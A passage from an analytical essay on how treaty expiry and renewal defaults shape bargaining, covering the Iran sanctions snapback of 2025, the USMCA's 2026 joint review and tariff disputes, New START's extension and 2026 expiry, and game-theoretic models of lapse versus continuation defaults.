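The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), posed a harder problem. The Council had imposed sanctions on Iran in several resolutions between 2006 and 2010. Under the deal, Iran would accept inspections and limits on its nuclear programme, and the sanctions would end. But if the Council simply lifted them and Iran then broke the deal, new sanctions would need nine votes and the consent of Russia and China. If the Council left the old sanctions in force, Iran would have little reason to sign, since the United States could use its reverse veto to keep them.

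The negotiators' solution, usually known as "snapback", was to lift the sanctions on terms that made them return by default after a complaint. The Council adopted it unanimously in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. The process has four steps:

1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of another participant's commitments.
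2. Council members have ten days to submit a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does, the Council's president must submit one and put it to a vote within thirty days of the notification.
3. The draft needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive decision.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can stop the process by withdrawing its notification before then.

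Under this procedure the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, not on whether to impose new sanctions. Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, while the United States, Britain or France can veto any attempt to keep them lifted. President Barack Obama told Americans, "We won't need the support of other members of the U.N. Security Council".

Galbraith calls this kind of clause a trigger termination, because it allows someone other than the Council to end all or part of a resolution. She divides it into three parts: the activator, who can start the process; the standard the activator must apply; and the time before the termination takes effect. The Council had used triggers a few times before 2015, but it had made the UN secretary-general the activator and set fairly specific standards.

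| Resolution | Activator | Standard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1021 (1995), sanctions from the Yugoslav wars | Secretary-general | Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia have signed the Dayton peace agreement | A fixed period after his report |
| 1267 (1999), certain sanctions on the Taliban | Secretary-general | The Taliban have handed over Osama bin Laden | On his report |
| 2231 (2015), relief from sanctions on Iran | Any state participating in the deal | The state believes there is significant non-performance | Thirty days |

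The first two gave the activator little influence, since he could only report whether a specific event had happened. A participant in the Iran deal had much more discretion and could threaten a notification to demand changes in another participant's conduct. Galbraith expected governments to be cautious about carrying out the threat, partly because a state that acted alone might suffer politically.

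She also argued that the Council could lawfully give this power to a single state if there was enough protection against arbitrary use, and that Resolution 2231 had enough, "though with little room to spare". In her view, the main protection was that a state had to believe in good faith that there was significant non-performance. If it plainly did not believe this, other governments could treat the notification as invalid and refuse to restore the sanctions.

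### The snapback of 2025

The mechanism would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day. Unless a government triggered it before then, the old sanctions would be gone for good.

Reuters' *UNSC decides not to lift Iran sanctions* (2025) reports that Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August, accusing Iran of breaking the deal. They offered to extend the resolution, which would have kept the trigger available, if Iran cooperated with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September. Russia considered this serious progress, but France said that inspections had not resumed and that Iran had still not disclosed the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.

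As the Council's president that month, South Korea submitted the draft to keep the sanctions lifted, Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft, nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

Under snapback, the sanctions returned after nine members voted against relief. If Resolution 2231 had lifted the sanctions without this trigger, those nine members would have had to propose restoring them. They would have had exactly the nine votes they needed, but Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal and kept the sanctions lifted.

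The relief draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had a veto. If it had won those five votes, Britain, France and the United States, which all opposed it, could each have vetoed it.

Russia and China then proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, until 18 April 2026, to allow more time for diplomacy. The Council rejected the proposal on 26 September by the same 4–9–2 vote. Both sides had offered an extension, one with conditions and one without, but neither would accept the other's terms. The Council had divided in much the same way over Syria in 2023. The thirty-day period ran out without an agreement, and the sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

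### The dispute over whether it was valid

Russia, China and Iran denied that the Europeans had lawfully used the mechanism. Russia called the three governments "chronic violators" of the deal and of Resolution 2231, and said there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for the notification. China blamed the crisis on the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, depriving Iran of the economic benefits it had been promised. Britain answered that the resolution required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be significant non-performance (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

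Under Galbraith's standard, the European position was strong on the facts. France cited IAEA reports that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits. Iran denied any breach, but China, one of its supporters, argued that American pressure had forced Iran to "scale back its compliance". That makes it hard to argue that the Europeans did not really believe there was non-performance.

The better objection is that the Europeans had not properly used the deal's internal dispute process, which a complaining participant had to use first and which could take up to 35 days. The two sides disagreed about this. The British argument was based on paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, which does not make that process a condition for a valid notification.

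No court or UN body has settled the question. After the vote on 26 September, Russia's delegate said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", while Britain insisted that all states had to comply with the restored sanctions. Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive them "null and void", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. On 18 October, China, Iran and Russia wrote to the UN that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions on Iran had expired.

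Each side therefore claims that a different default took effect. The Europeans hold that the sanctions returned in September and remain until the Council lifts them, which again gives the United States, Britain and France a reverse veto. Russia holds that the notification was void and the sanctions ended permanently in October. Snapback kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce sanctions they consider invalid.

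### What differs in a treaty

The Council's record is a better guide to who can block a decision than to how long a treaty will last. Members choose the default when they adopt a measure, and they tend to put expiry dates on measures they distrust. China, for example, described the Syrian aid mechanism as a temporary arrangement made under specific circumstances. A measure with an expiry date may therefore end sooner partly because it had weaker support from the start.

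States under sanctions also have less power in the Council than they would have in a treaty. Iraq and North Korea had no vote on the sanctions against them. An arms treaty limits the weapons of its own parties, and many such treaties let parties withdraw. Russia, by contrast, could not withdraw from the North Korea sanctions in 2024, although other members accused it of ignoring the sanctions.

When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, it could restore its own sanctions, but the UN sanctions remained lifted because leaving the deal did not end Security Council Resolution 2231. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that it had given up that right by leaving the deal, and the Council's president took no action. The Trump administration declared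 the UN sanctions restored anyway, but most governments ignored the claim, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

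## What happened when one party withheld renewal?

Russia's veto in July 2023 took effect at once because the Security Council's mandate for aid to Syria had expired the day before. A treaty can instead keep its obligations in force for years after a party refuses to renew. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada provides for ten years, and the United States declined to renew it at the first opportunity, in July 2026. New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had no such period and expired in February 2026.

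### A sixteen-year term with a review in year six

The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement on 1 July 2020 and keeps most trade among the three countries free of tariffs. Under Article 34.7, it ends after 16 years, on 1 July 2036, unless each party confirms that it wants another 16. The parties hold a joint review on the sixth anniversary, when each head of government states in writing whether to extend. If all three agree, the extension is automatic and the next review comes six years later. If any of them declines, the parties hold a review every year for the rest of the term. According to the law firm White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), the leaders can still extend the agreement at any time by confirming in writing.

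Article 34.6 gives each party a separate right to withdraw on six months' notice. Under the official text published by Global Affairs Canada, the agreement stays in force for the other two. An American withdrawal would leave Canada and Mexico bound to each other, while an American refusal to renew would eventually end the agreement for all three. A refusal at the first review would take ten years to end the agreement, compared with six months for a withdrawal to take effect.

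During the negotiations, the first Trump administration originally proposed a much shorter term, under which the agreement would expire after five years unless all three parties chose to continue it. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) reports that an American trade official told a Senate subcommittee in 2017 that such a clause would keep agreements from going out of date, and that it took "a fair amount of political pressure" to get countries to negotiate. Canada and Mexico objected that the clause would make investment too uncertain, and much of American business agreed. The United States then offered several modifications. Brookings' *USMCA review upcoming elections and a path forward* reports that Canada and Mexico still disliked the final version but accepted it as part of the overall package.

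Under the five-year clause, the agreement would have expired on 1 July 2025, less than six months into President Donald Trump's second term, unless he and the other two leaders had agreed to keep it. The compromise preserved his power to refuse but delayed the resulting expiry by more than a decade.

A single leader can still end the USMCA in 2036 by not confirming its renewal. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) argues that "sunset clause" is the wrong name for this arrangement, because expiry is there to make governments carry out the reviews and is not the clause's main purpose. That may be a fair account of what the negotiators hoped for, but it doesn't change who can block renewal.

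### The review of July 2026 and the talks that followed

When the parties met online on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the USMCA, but the United States did not. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that his government would not renew the agreement "in its current form" and would keep working on its "shortcomings" and on American trade deficits with both countries. His statement also confirmed that the agreement remained in force (*Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, reproduced by WTAQ, 2026). Mexico's economy secretary, Marcelo Ebrard, stressed that the refusal was not a withdrawal (*Confirma Ebrard revisiones anuales del T-MEC tras negativa de EU a extenderlo*, Vanguardia, 2026).

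By then the three governments were already in a dispute over tariffs. In 2025, Trump had used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports that threaten national security, to put tariffs on steel, aluminium and vehicles. These tariffs applied to Canada and Mexico, although vehicles that met the USMCA's rules got some exemptions. On 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after the review, he announced an additional 50 per cent duty on a list of Canadian goods. He used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which allows penalties on countries that discriminate against American trade. The new duty applies even to goods that qualify for duty-free treatment under the USMCA, as The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026) explains.

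The threat brought Canada into intensive talks in August. The United States offered to halve its 50 per cent tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and reportedly its 25 per cent tariff on cars. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the Americans tried in the last hours to restrict Canada's freedom to make trade deals with other countries. He also objected that the vehicle tariff cut would exclude heavy pickup trucks built in Ontario, and that the United States was pressing against French-language requirements and Quebec's cultural safeguards (Investing News Network's *Canada-US Trade Deal Collapses, Ford Calls for Critical Minerals Cutoff* (2026)). Greer blamed new Canadian demands. Carney suspended the talks on 21 August, and the duties took effect just after midnight.

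Canada retaliated in September with tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. Trump had threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars, trucks and parts to 50 per cent on 1 January 2027, but had not ordered this by 2 December (CP24's *Charette says interim deal with U.S. deal possible after midterm defeats* (2026)). Talks resumed in the autumn. On 3 December, Carney said the talks had made progress and removed some red lines, but that Canada was not bound by "artificial deadlines". He added that the United States was not interested in the existing agreement (Infobae's *Carney rechaza fijar plazos para alcanzar un acuerdo comercial con EE.UU* (2026)).

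Mexico was more accommodating. It began formal negotiations on the USMCA with the United States, created a mechanism to review foreign investment in sensitive industries, and tightened its monitoring of steel and aluminium imports. At the start of December, the two governments were working on an interim deal for their presidents to sign at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 December, according to people who spoke to Politico (Infobae, *Sheinbaum y Trump podrían firmar un acuerdo comercial el 14 de diciembre*, 2026). The deal would cut some American tariffs and perhaps prepare the way for talks on the USMCA's future, but it would not renew the agreement.

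| Deadline | What happens without a deal | Position on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026: joint review | The USMCA stays in force, with a review every year | The United States declined to extend |
| 22 August 2026: Section 338 duties | A 50 per cent duty on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods | The talks failed and the duties took effect |
| 1 January 2027: threatened vehicle tariff | The tariff on Canadian vehicles and parts doubles to 50 per cent | The two governments were still negotiating |
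| 1 July 2036: end of the term | The USMCA ends for all three parties | The three leaders could still extend it |

### How much leverage came from the extension rule?

American leverage appears to have come mostly from tariffs and the size of the American market. Canada and Mexico were mainly bargaining for tariff relief. President Claudia Sheinbaum said in late November that Mexico wanted lower Section 232 tariffs on vehicles, steel and aluminium (N+'s *Sheinbaum Espera en Diciembre Llegar a un Acuerdo con EUA Sobre T-MEC* (2026)). The United States did not impose those tariffs by refusing to renew, and renewing would not have removed them. Tariff dates also drove the Canadian talks.

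The United States had used similar pressure under NAFTA, which continued by default. The agreement had no end date, and any party could leave on six months' notice. In his first term, Trump repeatedly threatened to withdraw and imposed tariffs on Canadian and Mexican metals. Robert Lighthizer, his trade representative at the time, later called those tariffs "critical to changing the dynamics" of the negotiations. The United States obtained a new agreement, including the extension clause, even though it had no renewal to withhold.

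Market size makes these threats more effective. The August duties covered just over 5 per cent of Canada's exports to the United States (The Straits Times' *US-Canada trade talks collapse, triggering 50% Trump tariffs* (2026)), which implies total exports of a little under US$400 billion a year. The American economy is more than ten times as large as Canada's, so even if Canada matches American tariffs dollar for dollar, as Carney promised, losing the same amount of trade does far more damage to Canada.

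The extension rule still gave the United States something to offer in bargaining. Its August offer to Canada included the announcement of formal USMCA negotiations (NPR's *U.S.-Canada trade talks collapse minutes before deadline for tariffs to take effect* (2026)). Canada would have had less reason to want those negotiations if all three governments had renewed in July. But Canada rejected the whole offer, so the prospect of talks on renewal did not outweigh its objections to the other terms.

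The tariffs and the extension rule also reinforce each other, because higher American tariffs worsen Mexico's and Canada's no-treaty payoffs and so make the agreement more valuable to them. Without a trade agreement, the normal American tariff on a passenger car from a World Trade Organization member is 2.5 per cent, which a carmaker in Mexico could probably absorb. The Section 232 tariff adds 25 per cent, though vehicles that comply with the USMCA are partly exempt. If the United States keeps that tariff and ends the exemptions, an expiry could cost Mexican and Canadian carmakers much more than it would have before 2025.

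Tariffs can also reduce what a partner gets from an agreement while it is still in force. When the three governments signed the USMCA, the United States promised in side letters that any future Section 232 vehicle tariffs would exclude 2.6 million passenger vehicles a year from each neighbour. The Congressional Research Service says the legality of the present tariffs on Canada and Mexico is debated. For a Canadian exporter, failed talks in 2026 therefore meant remaining under an agreement whose benefits the United States had already reduced.

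Interim deals may also affect the eventual renewal talks. Baker Pineda (2026), in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, warns that what Mexico concedes for tariff relief could later become the baseline for North America. Mexico might then have to offer more for another sixteen years.

### What a ten-year tail does to the threat

A loss ten years away worries a government less than one starting next month. In the earlier bargaining example, a lapse default gave state X 15 more points than a continuation default. If the lapse came ten years after the refusal, and both states valued each future year 5 per cent less than the year before, X would gain only about 9 points. At 10 per cent, it would gain about 5.

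Even these figures overstate the threat, because a refusal need not be final. Americans will elect presidents in 2028 and 2032, and either winner could confirm the extension before July 2036. Canada and Mexico can therefore reject a demand in 2026 and hope for a better offer from a later president. The annual reviews give the United States repeated chances to ask for concessions, much as short mandates did for Russia over Syria. But a failed vote on Syria ended the authorisation within days, while a failed USMCA review in 2027 would leave the agreement with nine years to run.

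The events of 2026 fit this reasoning. The American refusal to renew in July did not interrupt trade, and in November Greer said that most goods still crossed the Canadian border duty-free (CityNews' *U.S. trade chief sees progress in Canada talks, raises China concerns* (2026)). Seven weeks after the refusal, Canada walked out of the talks. When the United States wanted a quick answer, it set a tariff deadline of weeks or months. Its August ultimatum did not include a threat to withdraw from the USMCA on six months' notice, even though withdrawal would have eliminated most of the agreement's remaining term.

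Withdrawal would have hurt American companies too, and the president might have faced a legal challenge. In its report on the USMCA implementing law, the Senate Finance Committee asserted that the United States needs Congress's consent to leave a trade agreement that Congress approved. Lawyers also debate whether the president alone may decide the American position on extension. In July, though, the administration only had to withhold its confirmation. The implementing law requires it to consult Congress and to report at least 70 days before each annual review, but neither duty requires the president to confirm an extension.

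The USMCA's expiry date can affect investment long before the agreement ends, because companies have less room to wait than governments do. Suppose that in 2027 a carmaker considers building a factory in Ontario that would open in 2029 and operate for fifteen years. The agreement's existing term covers only the first seven and a half of those years. If the carmaker needs longer access to the American market to recover its money, it may build in Ohio instead or postpone the decision.

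Canadian and Mexican officials made this argument against the original five-year proposal, and some members of Congress worried that even a mandatory review would discourage private investment. The trade specialist Viktor Kopylov told El Financiero in December 2026 that the most valuable result for Mexico would be predictable rules that release long-term investment, and that a temporary tariff cut would not provide lasting protection (*Sheinbaum y Trump firmarían acuerdo provisional en cumbre del T-MEC*). These statements come from officials and analysts, many of whom had a stake in the outcome, and do not measure how much investment the clause has deterred. A fall in Mexican or Canadian investment would not isolate the clause's effect either, because the tariffs discourage the same projects.

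If the effect is substantial, a long period between a refusal to renew and expiry protects the smaller economies less than the treaty text suggests. They would lose factories during those ten years, and some might move to the United States, which would then have a reason to leave the agreement unrenewed. The uncertainty would also hurt American manufacturers with suppliers in all three countries, so the net effect on American leverage is hard to predict. The protection also shrinks as expiry approaches. By July 2035, only a year will remain, and a refusal to renew will be a far more immediate threat.

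### New START: withholding an extension in 2020

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with every heavy bomber counted as one warhead. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years. Article XIV allowed the parties to extend it by agreement for up to five years. If they did nothing, the limits and inspections would end on the last day of the term.

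President Vladimir Putin offered in December 2019 to extend New START without conditions. The Trump administration held out for a commitment to limit all Russian warheads (including short-range ones, which the treaty did not cover), stricter verification, and a future agreement that would include China. China had a much smaller arsenal and refused to join the talks.

On 16 October 2020, with less than four months left before New START expired, Putin proposed a one-year extension with no conditions, and Washington rejected it. Four days later, Russia offered to freeze its total number of warheads for that year if the United States did the same and added no other conditions. This was a real concession, since New START had never limited the total. But the United States wanted to define and verify the freeze, Russia refused, and they did not reach a deal.

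The American election reduced the pressure that the deadline put on Russia. Joe Biden had said he would extend New START, and he took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before it expired. Once he had won, Russia could expect a better offer if it waited. The Trump administration also had trouble making a threat that would harm only Russia, because letting the treaty expire would have removed the limits and inspections for both sides.

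Biden dropped the conditions and proposed the full five years. Russia accepted, and the extension took effect on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline. Both American administrations could veto renewal under the same clause, but they used that power differently because they disagreed about how much the treaty was worth and whether Russia would make concessions to keep it. Biden gave up a chance to secure the warhead freeze but removed the risk that the treaty would expire within his first three weeks in office.

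### The expiry of 2026

The 2021 extension used up the five years that Article XIV of New START allowed. To prolong the treaty again, the parties would have had to amend it or conclude a new one, and either would normally have needed a Senate vote, which Biden avoided in 2021. Unlike the Trump administration in 2020, neither government in 2026 was withholding agreement to an extension that the treaty allowed.

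Much of the treaty was also no longer working before it ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data. As with the USMCA, the parties were getting less than the existing terms provided.

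On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did likewise. This would have been a political commitment, which needs no Senate vote and can be abandoned by either side without notice. The offer did not include inspections. Trump told reporters in October that it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had not concluded an agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

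That day, Trump called for experts to negotiate a new, modernised treaty rather than extend the old one. His administration still insisted that future arms control should involve China. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. By then, either government could legally exceed those limits, and without inspections the other would have to rely on satellites and its own intelligence to detect it.

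Lavrov's statement suggests that a legal limit can end without an immediate build-up. The longer both states seem likely to hold back, the less either has to fear from a lapse, and the less either will concede to avoid one. But a state that doubts that the other will hold back has a reason to prepare its own build-up.

### How far the two cases can be compared

Both treaties gave each party a veto over renewal, and in both cases a government used it without having to show that anyone had broken the rules. The cases suggest that the time left before a treaty expires affects when bargaining becomes serious. Russia made its best offer on New START within four months of the expiry, while the USMCA parties, with ten years left, concentrated on tariffs.

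But Trump was president both times the United States withheld renewal, in 2020 and in July 2026, and his preference for bargaining by ultimatum may explain the refusals as much as the lapse default does. He also threatened to leave NAFTA and did leave the INF Treaty, both of which continued by default. A president willing to give notice of withdrawal can create a deadline under that kind of treaty too, though giving notice is a more visible step than withholding renewal.

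The two agreements also differ too much for a comparison to isolate the effect of the tail. When an arms treaty between two rivals with similar arsenals lapses, neither side gains much that the other does not, while the United States has far more economic weight than either of its neighbours. The first Trump administration also asked for an expiry date because it already distrusted permanent trade agreements, so the later refusal to renew cannot show that the date caused the trouble. The USMCA has not lapsed, and if a later president signs the extension in 2030, the refusal of July 2026 will have reduced investment in the three countries and caused several years of uncertainty without ending the agreement.

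## Which default favours a leader, a laggard or the existing terms?

Tariffs, elections and one president's bargaining style all affected what happened after the United States withheld renewal in 2020 and 2026, so neither case shows whether being ahead gives a state a reason to want an expiry date. The Nash formula can isolate the effect of a lead.

Suppose a treaty is worth *T* in total. Under the existing terms, the leader gets *s₁* and the laggard gets *s₂*, which add up to *T*. Without the treaty they would get *d₁* and *d₂*. Under a lapse default, the formula gives the leader

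(*T* + *d₁* − *d₂*)/2.

Under a continuation default, the leader keeps *s₁*, as long as neither state would be better off leaving. Because the two shares add up to *T*, *s₁* equals

(*T* + *s₁* − *s₂*)/2.

The leader therefore does better under a lapse default when

*d₁* − *d₂* > *s₁* − *s₂*.

A leader gains from a lapse default when its advantage without the treaty exceeds its advantage under the existing terms. If its advantage without the treaty is smaller, the laggard gains instead. The formula again assumes that the states can shift benefits between them without loss and that they are jointly better off with the treaty than without one.

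A state can be ahead today and still have a poor no-treaty payoff, because that payoff covers the years after the treaty ends. In the example of X and Y, the treaty is worth 100 and gives each state 50. The no-treaty payoffs of 45 for X and 15 for Y fit a case where X leads and would pull further ahead without the treaty's limits. If Y would overtake X instead, the payoffs might be 25 for X and 45 for Y.

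| The lead without a treaty | No-treaty payoffs of leader and laggard | Result under a lapse default | Result under a continuation default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | 45 and 15 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 |
| Closing | 25 and 45 | 40 and 60 | 50 and 50 |

The leader whose lead is shrinking loses ten points under the lapse default, even though it has the better weapons or technology when the parties decide. It also prefers an early expiry date to a late one, because an early lapse gives it more years of advantage before the laggard overtakes it.

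### Terms that freeze a gap and terms that close it

The existing terms need not divide the benefits equally. Suppose the leader has 1,000 missiles and the laggard has 400. A treaty that limits each state to its present number preserves the gap, while one that limits both to 1,000 lets the laggard build 600 more and catch up. Assume the first treaty is worth 55 to the leader and 45 to the laggard, and the second is worth 45 to the leader and 55 to the laggard.

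| The lead without a treaty | Existing terms | Leader's result under lapse | Leader's result under continuation | Better default for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | Freeze the gap | 65 | 55 | Lapse, by 10 |
| Widening | Let the laggard catch up | 65 | 45 | Lapse, by 20 |
| Closing | Freeze the gap | 40 | 55 | Continuation, by 15 |
| Closing | Let the laggard catch up | 40 | 45 | Continuation, by 5 |

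In each row the laggard prefers the opposite default by the same number of points, since the total is always 100.

With these numbers, which default the leader prefers depends on whether its lead is widening or closing, and the existing terms determine how strong that preference is. More lopsided terms can reverse the preference. If the freeze were worth 70 to the leader, the leader would prefer continuation even with a widening lead, because a new bargain would give it only 65. If the catch-up terms were worth 35, the leader would prefer lapse even with a closing lead, because a new bargain would give it 40.

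A continuation default favours whichever state has better terms now than it could get in a new bargain. That may be the laggard, for example if the leader badly wanted its signature, or if it was ahead when it signed and has since fallen behind.

Continuation by default protects the existing terms against renegotiation, but not against a state that would rather have no treaty. Japan, a laggard, preferred no treaty to terms that froze the gap, and it gave notice in 1934.

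### A leader that fears an accident

The payoffs so far include only the money and security the two states lose when the treaty ends. A race to build a dangerous technology can also cause an accident that harms both. Suppose the leader believes that a race without limits has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident in which each state would lose 400 points, four times the treaty's whole value. The expected loss is 40 points, which would reduce the no-treaty payoff for a leader with a widening lead from 45 to 5.

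If the laggard thinks the chance of an accident is only 1 per cent, its own no-treaty payoff falls from 15 to 11. A lapse default then gives the leader 47 and the laggard 53. The leader would prefer a continuation default, which gives it 50, even though its technological lead is still growing. That lead is worth 30 points in the no-treaty payoffs, so the leader prefers continuation whenever its expected loss from an accident exceeds the laggard's by more than 30.

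If the laggard also believes the chance is 10 per cent, the no-treaty payoffs are 5 and −25. The difference is 30 again, and a lapse default gives the leader 65. The leader can therefore gain 18 points by convincing the laggard that the danger is real, so the laggard has a reason to distrust the leader's warnings, even accurate ones.

A shared fear of accidents still makes a lapse default riskier for the leader, because talks can fail even when both states want a treaty. Without the danger of an accident, the leader gets a certain 50 under continuation. Under a lapse default it gets 65 if renewal talks succeed and 45 if they fail, so it does better on average as long as the chance of failure is below 75 per cent. The danger of an accident reduces the 45 to 5, and the leader then does better only if the chance of failure is below 25 per cent.

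### A laggard that would race

A laggard can improve its bargaining position if it would respond to a lapse by racing. Suppose the leader would get 45 and the laggard 15 if the laggard held back after the treaty ended. If the laggard raced, the leader would have to spend more to stay ahead and would get 25, while the laggard would get 20. The laggard would therefore race, so the relevant no-treaty payoffs are 25 and 20. This reduces the leader's result under a lapse default from 65 to 52.5.

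The leader has no reason to believe the laggard's threat to race if racing would hurt the laggard too. If the laggard would get 10 by racing and 15 by holding back, the leader can expect it to hold back whatever it announces. A leader preparing for an expiry date therefore has a reason to make racing harder for the laggard, perhaps by denying it materials or components. The laggard has a reason to build factories before the treaty ends, if the treaty allows that, so that it could race more easily.

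### Before anyone knows who will lead

States choose a default when they draft a treaty, which may be long before they know who will be ahead at renewal. Suppose each of two states has an even chance of becoming the leader with payoffs of 45 and 15. Under a lapse default, each gets either 65 or 35, an average of 50. Under a continuation default with equal terms, each gets 50 for certain. Since the averages are equal, a state that dislikes risk should prefer continuation.

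That preference reverses if the uncertainty concerns the treaty itself. Suppose both states will have the same no-treaty payoff, but neither knows how the treaty will work in practice. Inspections might prove more intrusive for one of them, so that after some years the treaty is worth 70 to one state and 30 to the other. If the treaty continues by default, each state has an even chance of being stuck with 30, whereas if it lapses by default, they would renegotiate and return to 50 each.

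How much a state would give up for this protection depends on its attitude to risk. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its payoff, an even chance of 70 or 30 points is worth about 48 points to it. It would then give up as much as two points, in negotiating costs or other concessions, for a guarantee that the parties will rebalance the treaty.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has developed this idea of a limited term as insurance. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), she argues that states that don't know how the gains from an agreement will be divided can still make and keep one by learning from experience and renegotiating once they know more. Monotonous Menagerie's *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011) summarises the simplest version of the model, in which two states that dislike risk choose between one two-period agreement and two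 one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between.

The model predicts that states will favour a limited term more when they are less certain how the treaty will divide its gains, and less when there is more "noise", meaning unrelated events that obscure the treaty's effects. If two states become more secure under an arms treaty, for instance, they may not know whether to credit the treaty or a change of government. Renegotiating then takes as much effort as before, but they learn less from it.

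In an extended version, states can also choose one limited term followed by an indefinite agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came close to this, beginning with a 25-year term and becoming indefinite in 1995. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the American allies in Europe that insisted on the limited term worried about their security and economies. Some governments feared that the treaty would obstruct European integration, but it did not.

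The NPT fits the prediction, although diplomatic pressure as well as learning contributed to its extension. According to the summary, renegotiation in Koremenos's model reflects new information rather than changes in bargaining power. The model therefore leaves out the changes in bargaining power that make a lapse default risky for a laggard.

In *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?*, Koremenos (2002) uses the coffee trade as a case to argue that well-chosen terms and renegotiation provisions help agreements survive unpredictable shifts in power. A state that has grown stronger may break or leave an agreement that no longer reflects its position, and a planned renegotiation gives it another way to obtain better terms. Renegotiation therefore protects the agreement more than it protects the state that has become weaker, which will have to make concessions.

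A treaty can involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the leader's condition shows how to compare them. A lapse default exposes a state to the future difference between the no-treaty payoffs, while continuation exposes it to the future difference between the shares under the existing terms. If each state is equally likely to be on the losing side, a cautious state should choose the default with the smaller expected difference. Continuation is probably the better choice for a treaty on a well-understood weapon between rivals whose economies are growing at different rates. A limited term is probably better if the states' strength is stable and similar but the treaty's practical effects are unclear.

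Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, derives similar predictions about duration: states should use limited terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when renegotiation is more burdensome. She reports strong support for them. Limited terms are common, so many states seem willing to accept the burden of later renegotiation. But *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* attributes much of the choice to the laws and institutions that already surround a negotiation, so a limited term may reflect these as well as the drafters' uncertainty and aversion to risk.

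A short term does not prove that the parties lack commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, disputes the legal scholar Julian Nyarko's argument that formal treaties show stronger commitment than executive agreements because they last longer. According to the insurance argument, governments may accept demanding obligations only because they know they can revisit them.

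### Long treaties raise the stakes of the first bargain

A continuation default also makes the first negotiation harder, because each state expects to live with the result for longer. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, analysed this effect with a two-phase model. First, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Both prefer either deal to none, but each favours a different one. Once one state gives way, an enforcement phase begins, in which each repeatedly decides whether to comply or cheat.

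Theorists had usually emphasised that states are more likely to cooperate when they care about the future, because the threat of losing later benefits deters cheating. Fearon agreed that caring about the future helps enforce deals, but found that it can also slow bargaining. A state that expects to keep a deal for decades gains more from better terms, so it holds out longer.

In the model, the two deals are worth *x* and *y* a year to the first state, with *x* the larger. The states lose *c₁* and *c₂* a year while they have no agreement, and they discount future payoffs at a rate *r*. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

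(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c₁* + *c₂* − (*x* − *y*)]).

In Fearon's example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The expected delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63 per cent. If the states were more patient, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, the expected delay would be two years. These figures are for the least efficient equilibrium, and the states settle sooner in others.

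An advantage in a treaty is worth less if the treaty has a limited term. At a 10 per cent discount rate, an advantage worth one point a year is worth 10 points in a permanent treaty, about 9 in a 25-year treaty and about 4 in a five-year treaty. The NPT's 25-year term therefore lowered the stakes very little. A term probably has to be short to make a first agreement much easier to reach.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested the prediction on a random sample of agreements from different fields. Agreements without a limited term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements. Some of that delay may come from the subject of the agreement, because negotiators choose the duration and may give permanent terms to the subjects that are hardest to settle.

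Fearon also acknowledged that his model allows only two deals, while real negotiators can usually look for a compromise. If states know each other's payoffs and can make any offer, standard models predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. If they are unsure of each other's payoffs, long standoffs remain possible, as they are in renewal talks.

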